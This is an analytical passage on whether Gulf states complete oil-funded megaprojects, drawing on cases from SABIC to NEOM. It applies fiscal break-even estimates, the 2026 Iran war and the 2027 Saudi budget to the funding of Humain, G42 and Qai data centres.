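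The predictions differ most clearly when income falls for several years. If the first is right, sovereign funds will keep paying for data centres from savings while the government cuts other spending. If the second is right, the government will protect salaries and subsidies and delay the data centres. The AI program could then stop even if the ruler were entirely secure, since cutting it would be one of the easier ways for him to stay secure.

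## Do Gulf states finish the big projects they start with oil money?

Gulf governments have had several long falls in income, and what they kept building during them is the best available guide to what they would protect next time. Since the 1970s they have used oil money to start chemical companies, airlines, wheat farms and new cities, and the oil price collapsed in 1986, 1998, 2008 and 2014. Most of the factories, gas plants and reactors reached their planned size, often late, but most of the new cities fell far short of theirs.

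The oil prices below are averages for the launch year, in that year's dollars. The 1976 price of $13 would be more than $70 in today's dollars.

| Project | Launch and oil price | Promise | Next slump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi petrochemicals (SABIC, at Jubail and Yanbu) | 1976, $13 | Export industry using gas that the oilfields had been burning off | Plants opened while oil income collapsed | One of the world's largest chemical companies |
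| Saudi wheat | 1979, $32 | Self-sufficiency | Output kept rising after 1986 | Over 4 million tonnes in 1992; state buying ended in 2016 and later resumed on a small scale |
| Qatari liquefied gas | 1984, $29 | 6 million tonnes a year | First cargo only in late 1996 | 77 million tonnes a year by the end of 2010 |
| Emirates airline | 1985, $28 | Two leased aircraft and $10 million from Dubai | Grew through the 1986 crash | One of the world's largest international airlines |
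| King Abdullah Economic City | 2005, $55 | 2 million residents | Private money dried up in 2008 | A working port; residents in the thousands |
| Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | 2008, $97 | $22 billion zero-carbon city for 50,000 people by 2016 | Completion date moved to 2030 | A small part built |
| Barakah nuclear plant, Abu Dhabi | 2009, $62 | Four reactors, 5.6 GW, about $20 billion | Work continued from 2014 to 2016 | All four running by September 2024 |
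| NEOM, Saudi Arabia | 2017, $54 | $500 billion region; later a linear city for 9 million | Cuts began in 2024, before any slump | Linear city at a standstill; industrial port still under construction |

### Why petrochemicals survived the 1980s

In the early 1970s, Petromin, a state agency for oil and minerals, was responsible for nearly all Saudi industrial plans. Steffen Hertog's *Petromin* (2008) traces the agency from its founding in 1962 to its dissolution in 2005. In January 1975 its board approved a $13 billion program for the next five years, with three or four export refineries and up to seven petrochemical plants. Foreign partners warned that most of the large ventures would barely be profitable. The planners had also wrongly assumed that the supply of gas was unlimited.

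After King Faisal was assassinated in March 1975, Crown Prince Fahd took control of economic policy. Fahd thought the oil minister, Ahmad Zaki Yamani, and his circle had too much power, and that autumn he moved petrochemicals and mining to a new ministry under a minister he chose. The new team dropped or renegotiated every project it inherited. In 1976 it set up the Saudi Basic Industries Corporation (SABIC) with $2.8 billion of capital and a small management team. The state later sold 30% of the shares. A separate Royal Commission, which Fahd chaired, provided the land and infrastructure at Jubail and Yanbu.

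The Saudi government's oil revenue fell by more than 80% between 1981 and 1986. Most of SABIC's first plants had started up by 1985, and closing them would have saved the government almost nothing, because most of the money had already been spent and the gas they used cost very little. Foreign partners such as Exxon, Mobil and Shell also owned half of several plants and sold much of the output abroad.

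Petromin, which had kept responsibility for refining, fared much worse under the same king and the same oil price. Its refinery at Rabigh, a joint venture with the Greek shipping magnate John Latsis, ran far over budget and began production only in 1990. Industry insiders thought Latsis had overcharged for a simple plant. Between 1970 and 1984, Petromin's output of refined products rose only from 226,000 to 349,000 barrels a day.

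Even so, Petromin took decades to disappear. Fahd sacked its governor in 1986, and a successor company, Samarec, took over the refineries, spent heavily on salaries and offices, and could not cover its running costs. Aramco absorbed Samarec after 1993, but Petromin existed on paper until 2005. A national company's survival is therefore weak evidence that anyone still backs its plans.

Aramco bought PIF's 70% of SABIC in 2020, according to *Energy to the World*, the oil company's own history. The energy analyst Robin Mills, in *Aramco's Pickup of SABIC Suggests Diversification is Losing Steam*, read the deal as a sign that the region was partly retreating from its earlier diversification goals, or at least refocusing them. The sale gave PIF $69 billion to spend on newer projects, and SABIC kept operating. In November 2026, PIF again raised cash from Aramco, on a much smaller scale, by selling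 it 49% of Humain.

### Gas, reactors and airlines

Qatar founded its first gas-liquefaction company, Qatargas, in 1984, and the oil price halved two years later. The project moved slowly until 1992, when the Japanese utility Chubu Electric agreed to buy 4 million tonnes a year for 25 years. Banks could then lend against the contract. Oil prices fell again in 1998, to an average of $13 a barrel, but Qatar kept expanding. Humain also builds only as customers sign, though none of its customers is known to have signed for anything like 25 years.

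The Barakah nuclear plant had no export customer to rely on. Abu Dhabi awarded the contract to a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation in December 2009, and construction had been under way for two years when oil prices fell in 2014. In October 2016, with oil at about $50, Abu Dhabi's finance department lent the project $16.2 billion. The Korean company also took an 18% stake. The first reactor started up in 2020, three years late, mainly because training and licensing the operators took longer than planned. Abu Dhabi could keep paying for the plant through the slump because it had a rich treasury and few citizens to support, which favours its AI campus too.

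Gulf state airlines have mixed financial records. Emirates made a profit almost every year until the pandemic, when Dubai put in about $3 billion to keep it flying. Abu Dhabi's Etihad, founded in 2003, lost more than $4.5 billion between 2016 and 2018 after buying stakes in failing foreign airlines, and survived by cutting routes and aircraft orders. Bahrain's Gulf Air was the main reason its owner, the sovereign fund Mumtalakat, lost $718 million in 2011, according to the OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises in the Middle East and North Africa* (2013). All three airlines still fly, but Gulf governments rarely let a national airline close, so survival is a poor measure of commercial success.

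### Wheat, the wasteful project that lasted

From 1979 the Saudi government bought wheat from local farmers at about $1,000 a tonne, several times the world price. Farmers irrigated the desert with ancient groundwater that rain does not replace. The kingdom became self-sufficient in the mid-1980s, and output kept climbing through the oil crash until 1992, when the country was exporting wheat for far less than it had cost. The government cut its purchases sharply only after the expense of the 1990–91 Gulf War. In 2008 it decided to phase them out by 2016 to save water.

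Wheat comes close to a white elephant in Robinson and Torvik's sense, because it lost money while enriching people whose support the rulers valued. Well-connected landowners and farming companies collected the high price every year and had good reason to defend it. Data centres have no comparable lobby, because they employ few citizens once they are running and much of the money goes to foreign chipmakers. If AI programs outlast a slump, it will probably be because they earn money or because the ruler insists on keeping them.

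### Cities that needed people to come

In 2005, Saudi Arabia announced King Abdullah Economic City, on the Red Sea coast north of Jeddah. A Dubai developer, Emaar, was to build it mostly with private money, and the government planned similar "economic cities" at Hail, Medina and Jazan. When credit became scarce in 2008, so did buyers for the plots, and the government had to lend the developer $1.3 billion. Jazan came into use after Aramco built a refinery there, but the plan for Hail produced very little.

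Masdar City began construction in February 2008, a few months before the financial crisis. After a review in 2010, the planners delayed completion and gave up the zero-carbon target and a city-wide network of driverless pods. Masdar, the company that Mubadala founded in 2006 to develop renewable energy, did much better. It became an international builder of solar and wind farms and is a partner in Abu Dhabi's 5.2 GW solar plant.

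A chemical plant needs only a few buyers for one product, while a city needs tens of thousands of families and firms to move in at about the same time. Each of them would rather wait until the others have arrived. An AI campus looks more like the chemical plant in this respect, since one 100 MW hall can earn money before the rest of the site is built. That also makes it easy to stop after the first few halls.

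### NEOM in late 2026

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced NEOM in October 2017 as a $500 billion region in Saudi Arabia's north-west. Its centrepiece, The Line, was to be a pair of mirrored walls 500 metres high and 170 kilometres long, with 9 million people living between them. The government unveiled The Line in January 2021, after a year in which oil averaged $42 a barrel. By April 2024, with oil above $80, it had made its first big cut to the project, reducing the section due by 2030 to 2.4 kilometres. The oil price alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a Gulf ruler will do.

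Work on The Line has stopped, according to Hochwarth's *The Line wird immer kleiner* (2026), which attributes the halt to costs, engineering and politics. In April 2026 PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, confirmed that The Line was no longer a priority and was not vital before 2030, but denied that PIF had cancelled any projects. Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026), a Reuters report, nevertheless cites two sources who said plans for a $2.5 billion football stadium inside The Line were on hold indefinitely. Ten days later, Martin's *Saudi set to drop plans for five 2034 World Cup stadiums* (2026) reported that the kingdom was preparing to give up five of its 15 venues. Construction of the Mukaab, a giant cube-shaped skyscraper in Riyadh, had already stopped by January.

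NEOM has terminated construction contracts, and South Korean companies that had counted on more work there are turning to petrochemical and power plants, according to *쪼그라든 네옴 사업에 중동 수주 뚝* (신, 2026) in the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo. Tim Callen, a former head of the International Monetary Fund's mission to Saudi Arabia, puts PIF's write-downs for 2024 and 2025 at nearly $30 billion across all its holdings, according to *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026).

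One part of NEOM, the industrial port city of Oxagon, is growing. It is becoming the main priority, according to MEED's *Oxagon takes centre stage at Neom*, and MEED's *Neom's industrial pivot gathers pace* links the change to a wider Saudi preference for projects with clearer commercial returns. Contractors submitted final offers for Oxagon's roads and utilities in November (MEED's *Contractors submit final offers for Oxagon infrastructure* (2026)). Humain and DataVolt are also building their first 100 MW there, so the AI program has so far gained from NEOM's troubles.

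Ali Shihabi (2026), in *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot*, argues that the kingdom was right to revise NEOM decisively and that its willingness to do so is no weakness. Shihabi has served on NEOM's advisory board, which gives him a reason to be generous, but his argument has force because finishing The Line would have wasted far more money than stopping it. Lenders and foreign cloud companies will still notice how quickly the crown prince's favourite project became optional while the official position remained that nothing had been cancelled. If Humain's plans shrink, the first sign will probably be a site that stays "on hold" or a tender that never closes.

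### Who paid after 2014

The oil price fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to under $30 in January 2016. The Saudi government's reported capital spending, which pays for construction and equipment, fell from roughly 370 billion riyals in 2014 to about 134 billion ($36 billion) in 2016. This accounted for more than four-fifths of the fall in total spending, which was about 280 billion riyals. Current spending, mostly salaries and other running costs, fell by about 6%. The finance ministry changed its accounting categories during those years, so the shares are approximate, but the gap between the two declines is too wide for that to explain.

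In January 2015, with oil already below $50, Saudi Arabia's new king, Salman, gave public employees a bonus of two months' pay. In September 2016 the government cut ministers' salaries by 20% and suspended many civil service bonuses and allowances. It restored the allowances seven months later. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar all raised petrol prices in 2015 or 2016.

Construction companies were hit hardest. The Saudi government fell tens of billions of riyals behind on its bills. The Saudi Binladin Group, one of the kingdom's largest builders, reportedly laid off 77,000 foreign workers in 2016, and some who had not been paid set fire to company buses in Mecca. Saudi Oger, another large builder, closed in 2017 after leaving thousands of migrant workers unpaid in their camps.

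Much the same had happened in the mid-1980s, when cuts in government investment bankrupted tens of thousands of Saudi contracting companies (Hertog 2013, *The private sector and reform in the Gulf Cooperation Council*). Since then Gulf governments have devoted a larger part of their budgets to current spending, and in lean years they have put state employees and consumers ahead of business. Private companies employ few citizens and pay little tax, so a ruler loses little public support by paying companies late.

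The second prediction in the research on rentier states, that a government short of money will protect salaries and delay data centres, therefore fits the Saudi evidence well, but it fits Abu Dhabi less well, since Barakah went ahead. But the Saudi government also launched Vision 2030, its plan to reduce reliance on oil, and then NEOM in the same years that it was leaving contractors unpaid. The cuts fell hardest on projects from the previous reign, while the crown prince still started his own during the slump.

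A data-centre contractor is safest when a foreign customer or lender pays the bills. The Saudi government may be moving toward this arrangement, since MEED's *Saudi pre-budget leans on borrowing to fund projects* (2026) reports that the government's plans for 2027 rely on debt and private capital for priority projects.

### Hertog's explanation for the companies that worked

In his 2010 article *Defying the Resource Curse*, Hertog tried to explain why several Gulf monarchies had built profitable, well-run state companies. Economists expected state companies to be inefficient, and rentier state theory predicted that those in oil states would be even worse. His best-known example is Saudi Arabia's SABIC, and others come from the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. He contrasts these companies with those in Kuwait and in oil states outside the Gulf, which did worse.

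He gives two country-level conditions. First, the rulers had never built their power on mass political movements, so they had not promised the public a share in running industry. Second, they could make economic policy without bargaining with unions, parties or a strong parliament. Kuwait met neither condition fully, and its state oil company gave populist political groups a stake.

Those conditions allow rulers to create a good company but do not compel them to. The company also needs a clear instruction to make a profit, managers who can hire, fire and invest without interference, and protection from ministries that want to use it for jobs and favours. SABIC had these and Petromin lacked them, although both belonged to the same monarchy. Hertog's history of Petromin attributes the difference to a few princes and officials, their rivalries and the people they chose to promote.

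Other research on state companies in the region supports this. Amico (2017), in *Arab States as Shareholders*, found that state companies often performed poorly where executives and boards lacked autonomy and the firm worked as an arm of the civil service. Gulf companies, which had businesspeople on their boards, did better. She adds that the UAE has relied more on linking companies through shared directors and a common strategy than on making them independent. In *Can there be good Middle Eastern state-owned enterprises?* (Good Authority, 2015), Abdulwahab Alkebsi credits SABIC and the Emirati telecoms company Etisalat with adopting private-sector practices, but asks whether profit is enough if a company helps sustain an exclusive patronage system.

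Some of the Gulf state companies' success comes from cheap gas. Hertog's 2013 paper reports that Gulf industry paid less than a fifth of the usual price elsewhere for gas as a raw material, so part of a chemical company's profit is really oil and gas rent. Amico notes that few of the sectors with state companies have opened to competition, that the UAE exempts such companies from its competition law, and that no Arab government publishes data on how they perform. The companies may be as good as Hertog thinks, but they have not been seen competing on equal terms at home.

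A more serious difficulty for predicting Humain is that insulation protects a company from ministries and job-seekers but not from the ruler. Rabigh was Fahd's "pet project", and he let it go badly wrong. NEOM is also a company outside the ministries, with direct access to the crown prince and highly paid professional managers, but it had no product that anyone had agreed to buy. Of Hertog's two company-level conditions, the instruction to make a profit seems to distinguish SABIC from NEOM better than insulation does.

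### Humain, G42 and Qai against the same conditions

Humain partly meets the profit condition. It rents out computing capacity and paces construction to signed contracts, and outside lenders review its finances. But it also runs a national language model and plans a $10 billion venture fund, whose success would be hard to measure. On insulation, the ruler protects Humain but can also influence its decisions. Its chief executive has said he would build faster if the crown prince asked. Aramco is a promising shareholder because it is the best-run company in the kingdom. But the state also gives Aramco jobs outside its trade, such as building stadiums, and Humain could turn out to be one of those.

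G42 is a private company controlled by a member of the ruling family, so it falls outside Hertog's category, though it does the work of a state company. Microsoft owns shares in it and American cloud firms will use the campus, so it has commercial partners who can complain or leave. No ministry can fill it with unneeded staff. But its founder is also the national security adviser, so profit probably doesn't always come first. G42 comes closest to Amico's description of the UAE, where companies succeed through a network of people who sit on one another's boards. Such a network may be able to rescue a struggling project, but it may also hide the project's problems.

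Qai is a year old and belongs to QIA, a fund with long experience in commercial investing. Brookfield's role in the $20 billion venture should bring some discipline, if Brookfield is investing its own or its clients' money. Qai has no operating data centre or known large customer to judge it by.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These eight projects are a small sample, chosen because they are well known. Historians write about SABIC because it became large and about The Line because it was planned to be 170 kilometres long. The sample leaves out dozens of medium-sized projects that closed or did well with little attention. No Gulf government publishes a full list of what it has announced and what it has finished, so nobody can calculate a completion rate. Hertog's conditions have the same weakness, because he drew them from companies whose outcomes he already knew. Humain, G42 and Qai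 are closer to a fair test because their results are not yet known.

The hardest difference to allow for is how long the equipment lasts. Rabigh opened years late and over budget but was still refining oil decades later, whereas a chip bought in 2026 and left in a warehouse until 2031 would have lost most of its value. Stargate UAE is priced at $30 billion for one gigawatt, while Humain's rule of thumb, which probably leaves out many of the chips, gives $11–12 billion. This rough comparison suggests that more than half of the cost goes on hardware that is useful for only a few years.

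A delay therefore harms an AI program more than it harmed a refinery. The owner also has to buy new chips every few years to keep customers. Once SABIC's plants were running, the Saudi government could leave them alone through a bad decade, but Humain's owners would have to buy new chips during one, when the government, judging by its past behavior, would be cutting investment to pay salaries.

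## What happens to the AI programs when oil income falls?

Whether Humain's owners could keep buying chips through a decade of low oil income depends partly on how much oil money the Saudi government has left after its other spending. Analysts usually start with the fiscal break-even price, the oil price at which the government's budget balances. When the market price is well below that level, the government has to borrow, sell assets or cut spending.

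### Working out a break-even price

A rough estimate needs three numbers. Suppose a government earns O from oil at an average price of P dollars a barrel and runs a deficit of D. Each dollar on the oil price then brings in O/P. To close the deficit the price must rise by D divided by O/P, so the break-even price is

P + D × P/O = P × (O + D)/O

Saudi Arabia's finance ministry expects 2026 to end with revenue of 1,191 billion riyals, spending of 1,436 billion and a deficit of 245 billion ($65 billion), according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). Oil averaged $88.7 a barrel in the first nine months. The finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, puts non-oil revenue at about 37% of spending (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves*, 2026). That is about 531 billion riyals, which leaves roughly 660 billion from oil.

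Each dollar on the oil price was therefore worth about 7.4 billion riyals, and closing the deficit would have required a price $33 higher. The estimated break-even price for 2026 is about $122. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Eyes $1 Trillion in Investment Opportunities as Non-Oil Revenues Triple* (2026) gives the non-oil share as 36%, and using that figure changes the break-even price by less than a dollar.

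The formula assumes that oil revenue moves in proportion to the price. But Aramco pays a higher royalty rate when oil is expensive, which would make the true figure lower. It also pays a base dividend that does not follow the price, which would make the true figure higher. In addition, the price covers nine months, while the deficit covers twelve.

The war distorts the result much more than any of this. Saudi output averaged 7.9 million barrels a day in those nine months, against 9.3 million a year earlier, and the government spent 123 billion riyals more than it had budgeted. The break-even would have been about $103 with the earlier output, and about $89 if spending had also matched the budget. The $89 figure is close to prewar forecasts, so the extra $33 or so is mostly due to the war and could shrink when it ends.

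### Six break-evens, and the spending they leave out

Oil and gas supply about 60% of budget revenue across the Gulf states, according to BNP Paribas' *Gulf States* (2025), but the oil prices they need to balance their budgets differ widely. MEED's analysis of Emirati oil policy cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates of just under $50 a barrel for the UAE and close to $90 for Saudi Arabia. In May 2026, EnterpriseAM gave $43–45 for the UAE and Qatar and about $85 for Saudi Arabia.

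For the other three states, the best recent guide is a prewar forecast from the rating agency Fitch, reported in The Times Kuwait's *Fitch predicts Brent crude at $63 in 2026*. Fitch thought $63 a barrel would give Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE a surplus and roughly balance Oman's budget. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia needed a higher price, about $88 for Saudi Arabia. The last column below comes from the IMF's *Enhancing Resilience to Global Shocks* (2025), which called for tighter budgets over the medium to long term in four of the six states.

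| State | Break-even price per barrel | Did the IMF call for a tighter budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $43–45 | No |
| UAE | $43–50 | No |
| Kuwait | Below $63 on Fitch's reckoning | Yes |
| Oman | About $63 | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | $85–90 | Yes |
| Bahrain | Well above $63 | Yes |

Of the three states with large AI programs, two have the lowest break-evens in the Gulf and the third has one of the highest.

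These figures cover only the government's budget, and most of the money for Gulf AI never passes through it. When PIF put capital into Humain, the finance ministry's deficit did not change. The budget balance therefore doesn't show how much cash PIF has. In 2026, every 100 billion riyals ($27 billion) that PIF spent at home would have added about $13 a barrel to the Saudi break-even oil price if the government had paid for it. PIF has some income of its own, so the real addition is smaller, but a break-even near $90 still understates the oil price the kingdom needs to fund everything its rulers have promised.

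Kuwait's official budget leaves out what its sovereign fund earns abroad, so the country looks poorer than it is. According to Alhurra, the draft budget for 2026–27 had a deficit of 9.8 billion dinars (about $32 billion). Fitch forecasts a surplus, probably because it counts the fund's earnings.

### High prices and blocked exports

In 2026 oil tankers stopped running and the price rose, whereas in an ordinary oil slump the price falls and shipments continue. Brent crude, the international benchmark, reached $126 at the end of April, according to EnterpriseAM, and was still just above $100 in May. It fell after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, and the research firm BMI then cut its forecast of the year's average to $84, according to Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026).

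How each state fared depended on its route to the sea. When the Strait of Hormuz closed, crude output fell between February and March by 36% in Saudi Arabia, 46% in the UAE and 55% in Kuwait, according to Halabi, Itayim and Calik of the energy news service Argus. Output did not change in Oman, whose main ports lie outside the strait. Oman could sell the same amount of oil at a much higher price, and by April the IMF was forecasting a far larger surplus for Oman and a deficit for Qatar, as Alexander (2026) noted in his newsletter.

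| State | Crude output, February to March 2026 (million barrels a day) | Economic growth in 2026 | Budget | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.9 to 7.0 | –2.1% (official estimate) | Deficit of 4.9% of GDP | Debt to reach 35.9% of GDP by the end of 2027 |
| UAE | 3.5 to 1.9 | IMF cut its forecast in October | Room to spend more, according to the IMF | Abu Dhabi sold bonds privately in April |
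| Qatar | Mainly a gas exporter, with no route but the strait | –15.6% (IMF) | Planned a $6 billion deficit before the war | No figure |
| Kuwait | 2.6 to 1.2 | –16.7% (IMF) | Planned a $32 billion deficit before the war | Sold bonds privately in April |

EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026) reports the IMF's forecasts for Qatar and Kuwait, which assume that the strait starts to reopen in March 2027. Qatar has perhaps the lowest break-even oil price in the Gulf, yet it suffered one of the worst contractions. A low break-even protects a government when oil is cheap, but it does little when the country cannot ship its product, so Qatar has to rely on its savings.

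Saudi Arabia's real GDP, which reflects the volume of oil produced and not its price, shrank in 2026, but its oil income grew. Argaam's *Budget* reports that the ministry put oil revenue for 2025 at 590 billion riyals, so the inferred 660 billion for 2026 is a rise of about 12%. The pipeline to the Red Sea made this increase possible. In July the IMF (2026) wrote that higher prices had more than offset the lost volumes and produced a windfall.

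The deficit also shrank, but by less than forecasters had expected. In March Monica Malik, chief economist at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, thought the war might ease the kingdom's finances if it could pump more oil afterwards, according to Semafor's *Iran war could narrow Saudi Arabia’s deficit* (2026). In July the IMF expected the deficit to fall from 5.8% of GDP in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026, but the ministry now puts the 2026 figure at 4.9%. Revenue was 3.7% above budget, but spending exceeded it by 9.4% because the government stockpiled food, supported public service companies and brought forward military plans.

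Growth forecasts were further off. In April the IMF's regional director, Jihad Azour, said the Iran war's effect on Saudi Arabia would be "short-lived and limited", provided the war was short (Gulf Times, *Middle East states face uneven fallout from Iran war*). The IMF then expected the six Gulf economies to grow by 2% in 2026. By October it expected them to shrink by 4.8% that year and rebound by 9.1% in 2027 (Salman, 2026, *From war shock to comeback*). The forecast for Kuwait fell from –0.6% in April (The National, 2026, *How Gulf economies fight back from effects of the Iran war*) to –16.7%. The 2027 forecasts may also prove wrong.

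The events of 2026 test some states' AI programs more than others. Humain raised its 2030 target in a year when Saudi oil income rose, so its resilience to falling income remains untested. Abu Dhabi's campus offers better evidence, because builders finished the halls for the first 200 MW even though Emirati oil output nearly halved within a month. Qatar's income collapsed, which would make it the clearest test, but Qai has built nothing that a shortage of money could stop. Qatar has kept investing elsewhere. Hancock notes that in November it and Brookfield, its partner in Qai, pledged $16.5 billion for Germany.

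### What the Saudi government plans to spend in 2027

The Saudi cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Salman, approved the 2027 budget on 24 November, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027* (2026). On the same day the Houthis struck PIF's headquarters in Riyadh. The budget cuts total spending by 3.1% from the 2026 estimate and has a deficit of 191 billion riyals, or 3.6% of GDP.

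The table compares it with what the government originally approved for 2026, from Argaam, and what the government now expects to have spent that year, from MEED. Some of the 2026 estimates are approximate because they are calculated from MEED's percentage changes.

| Billion riyals | 2026 as approved | 2026 estimate | 2027 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 240 | 255 | 263 |
| Health and social development | 259 | 304 | 256 |
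| Education | 202 | 205 | 195 |
| Municipal services | 72 | 83 | 93 |
| Infrastructure and transport | 35 | 41 | 38 |
| General items, including mega projects | 236 | 257 | 272 |
| Total spending | 1,313 | 1,436 | 1,392 |
| Capital spending, within the total | 162 | 182 | 178 |

Nearly all of the 16% fall in health and social development spending reverses the overspending of 2026. Compared with the original plan, the cut is about 1%. The cut to education is clearer, since it gets less than in either version of the 2026 figures. Military spending is almost 10% above the original plan, and the Houthi strikes make a reduction unlikely.

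Financing costs rise by 31%, and MEED says cuts to utility subsidies will offset the increase. According to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026), Al-Jadaan said that 89–90% of the government's debt has a fixed interest rate and that more than half of it costs less than 3%. The increase in financing costs therefore comes mostly from new loans and refinancing. The benefit of these low rates will fade as the debt matures.

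Capital spending is 10% higher than the government approved for 2026. After 2014, by contrast, the Saudi government cut construction by much more than salaries. The comparison is imperfect, because some of this capital spending is military, and MEED reports that the ministry attributes the slight fall from 2026 to weapons plans that it had already brought forward. Still, the government is not yet behaving as it did in 2016. It has more oil income than it did then and is willing to borrow.

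Al-Jadaan presents the deficits as a strategic choice and points out that reserves have grown by about 20% since 2022. The argument is partly fair, since Saudi debt is low by the standards of large economies. But reserves can grow alongside deficits if the government borrows to cover them, as Saudi Arabia is doing. *沙特2027年预算出炉* (刘, 2026), a summary for a Chinese financial news site, reports that public debt should reach 1,920 billion riyals by the end of 2027, while government reserves at the central bank stay at 399 billion.

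AI projects will probably get little money directly from this budget. According to MEED, the main recipients of capital in 2026 included the Red Sea tourism project, the entertainment city of Qiddiya, water and sewage schemes and Riyadh's roads, none of which is an AI project. For 2027 the ministry promises to continue priority projects and complete certain gigaprojects, without saying which. The budget may pay for power lines and roads that serve data centres, but funding for the buildings and chips depends on PIF, Aramco and lenders. The crown prince said in his remarks on the budget that PIF would continue to develop strategic and promising sectors and work more closely with private companies.

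### PIF is short of cash

PIF's four main sources of money are capital from the government, state assets transferred to it, borrowing, and investment returns. A government with a deficit has little capital to give. Returns have suffered too. Tim Callen counts nearly $30 billion in write-downs for 2024 and 2025. A write-down is an accounting loss and takes no cash out of the fund, but it means that PIF no longer expects to recover money it has already spent, and it leaves fewer assets to borrow against or sell.

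That leaves borrowing and sales. Hancock lists a $7 billion bond in May and a €2.8 billion (about $3 billion) loan from 25 banks, guaranteed by Italy's export credit agency. PIF plans to return to the bond market in early 2027. It is also considering raising money against the future revenues of some of its companies, which would bring in cash now but reduce later income. Callen told Hancock that PIF would have to concentrate on projects that still make sense at higher interest rates. In July the IMF advised PIF to be more selective and to leave more to private investors.

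More selective spending could favour Humain over a stadium, because Humain has paying customers. It could also lead PIF to withhold money until those customers have signed. Either way, PIF's support for Humain now depends on the cost of borrowing and the crown prince's enthusiasm.

### Does Aramco rescue Humain?

Callen expects more "public-to-public transactions", in which one state body sells to another, such as Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain. The $2.6 billion that Aramco is to pay in 2026 goes into Humain itself, so PIF's main gain is a partner to share future costs.

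By Humain's rule of thumb, its 3 GW target for 2030 would cost about $34 billion. If shareholders supply the 30% that Humain wants from them, they would pay roughly $10 billion, or about $2.6 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. Humain's owners would therefore need to repeat Aramco's contribution every year. Aramco earns tens of billions of dollars in profit and can afford this, but Humain would find it harder to borrow the other $24 billion.

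Lenders know Aramco well and trust it more than Humain, which was founded in 2025. Aramco also uses a lot of computing power, so it can be a customer. As a second owner, it gives Humain some protection if PIF's priorities change.

But the deal does little to separate the program from oil. PIF and its companies own about 16% of Aramco, so Aramco's dividends were already helping to pay for PIF's projects before the sale. Now Humain also draws on Aramco's cash directly. If the oil price falls, Aramco earns less, the government needs its dividends more, and PIF receives less, all in the same year. Aramco's dividends fell by about a third in 2025, when oil was cheaper than in 2024. In such a year, Aramco's board would have to choose among paying the government, investing in its oilfields and funding a data-centre company that it half owns.

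The sale also doesn't independently test Humain's value, because the state controls both the buyer and the seller. A foreign investor paying a similar price for a similar stake would have been much stronger evidence that the business can survive without state support. The deal protects Humain from PIF's shortage of cash, but it exposes the company more directly to a fall in the oil price.

### What a gigawatt costs

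Alexander's Baker Institute paper puts the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity at $10–20 billion or more, while the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, puts it at $30–50 billion. Much of the gap probably depends on whether the estimate includes the chips. Stargate UAE's $30 billion matches the low end of the Middle East Institute's range.

The Saudi capital budget for 2027 is $47.5 billion. One gigawatt would take between a fifth and two-fifths of it on Alexander's figures, and between about 60% and slightly more than all of it on the Middle East Institute's. At Stargate's price, 3 GW by 2030 would cost $90 billion, or nearly half of a capital budget of this size in each of the four years. The Saudi government could not find that much while also paying for water, roads and air defence, so its AI program has to run mainly on outside money.

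Abu Dhabi is in a different position. Its state oil company, ADNOC, alone plans to invest $150 billion between 2026 and 2030. That averages $30 billion a year, which equals the total price of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE project. Stargate UAE is a large project for the emirate, but Abu Dhabi has already shown that it can fund others of that size.

### Foreign investors during the war

Foreign direct investment, in which a foreign company buys or builds a business in the country, was already falling short of Saudi plans before the war. The kingdom attracted $33 billion in 2025 and wants $100 billion a year by 2030. In the second quarter of 2026 it received about $6 billion, 18% less than in the first quarter and a pace of about $24 billion a year. Callen told Hancock that he saw no evidence the 2030 target was within reach, even if the war ended.

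Those figures predate the worst attacks. In October the Houthis hit Riyadh's main airport four times in five days, and one strike killed 13 people and injured 309, according to *A growing security premium threatens Saudi Arabia’s investment project* (Hancock, 2026). The chief executives of Shell, TotalEnergies, BP and ExxonMobil stayed away from an energy congress in the city that month.

James Reeve, a consultant who used to work for PIF, told Hancock that investors were unlikely to withdraw money they had already invested and that new projects were at greater risk. Andreas Krieg, a security analyst at King's College London, expected investors to delay decisions and require higher returns, and he also expected "greater dependence on state capital".

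A data centre depends mostly on lenders and tenants, so the investment figures are only indirect evidence about Humain. A security premium would still raise the interest rate Humain pays, and each extra percentage point on $24 billion of debt costs $240 million a year. If foreign lenders hold back, Saudi banks may not be able to replace them. Chatham House's *The Iran war is exacting a heavy toll* (2026) reports that in January, before the fighting began, the kingdom's commercial banks already owed foreigners $57 billion more than foreigners owed them. The IMF has urged Saudi regulators to watch the banks' exposure to large projects.

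The war has made it harder to attract capital to the Gulf, but foreign companies still seek Gulf investment. Hancock mentioned in an October newsletter that SoftBank was in talks over $100 billion of Gulf investment in a new AI fund.

### Why the UAE left OPEC

The UAE announced on 28 April that it would leave OPEC and the wider OPEC+ alliance on 1 May. Abu Dhabi had joined OPEC in 1967, before the UAE existed.

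The fiscal case depends on spare capacity. Halabi and colleagues put the UAE's oil production capacity at 4.85 million barrels a day, with a target of 5 million by 2027, while its OPEC+ production target for March was 3.41 million. OPEC restricts output to support the price, and a member that has paid for wells it isn't allowed to use bears a large share of the cost.

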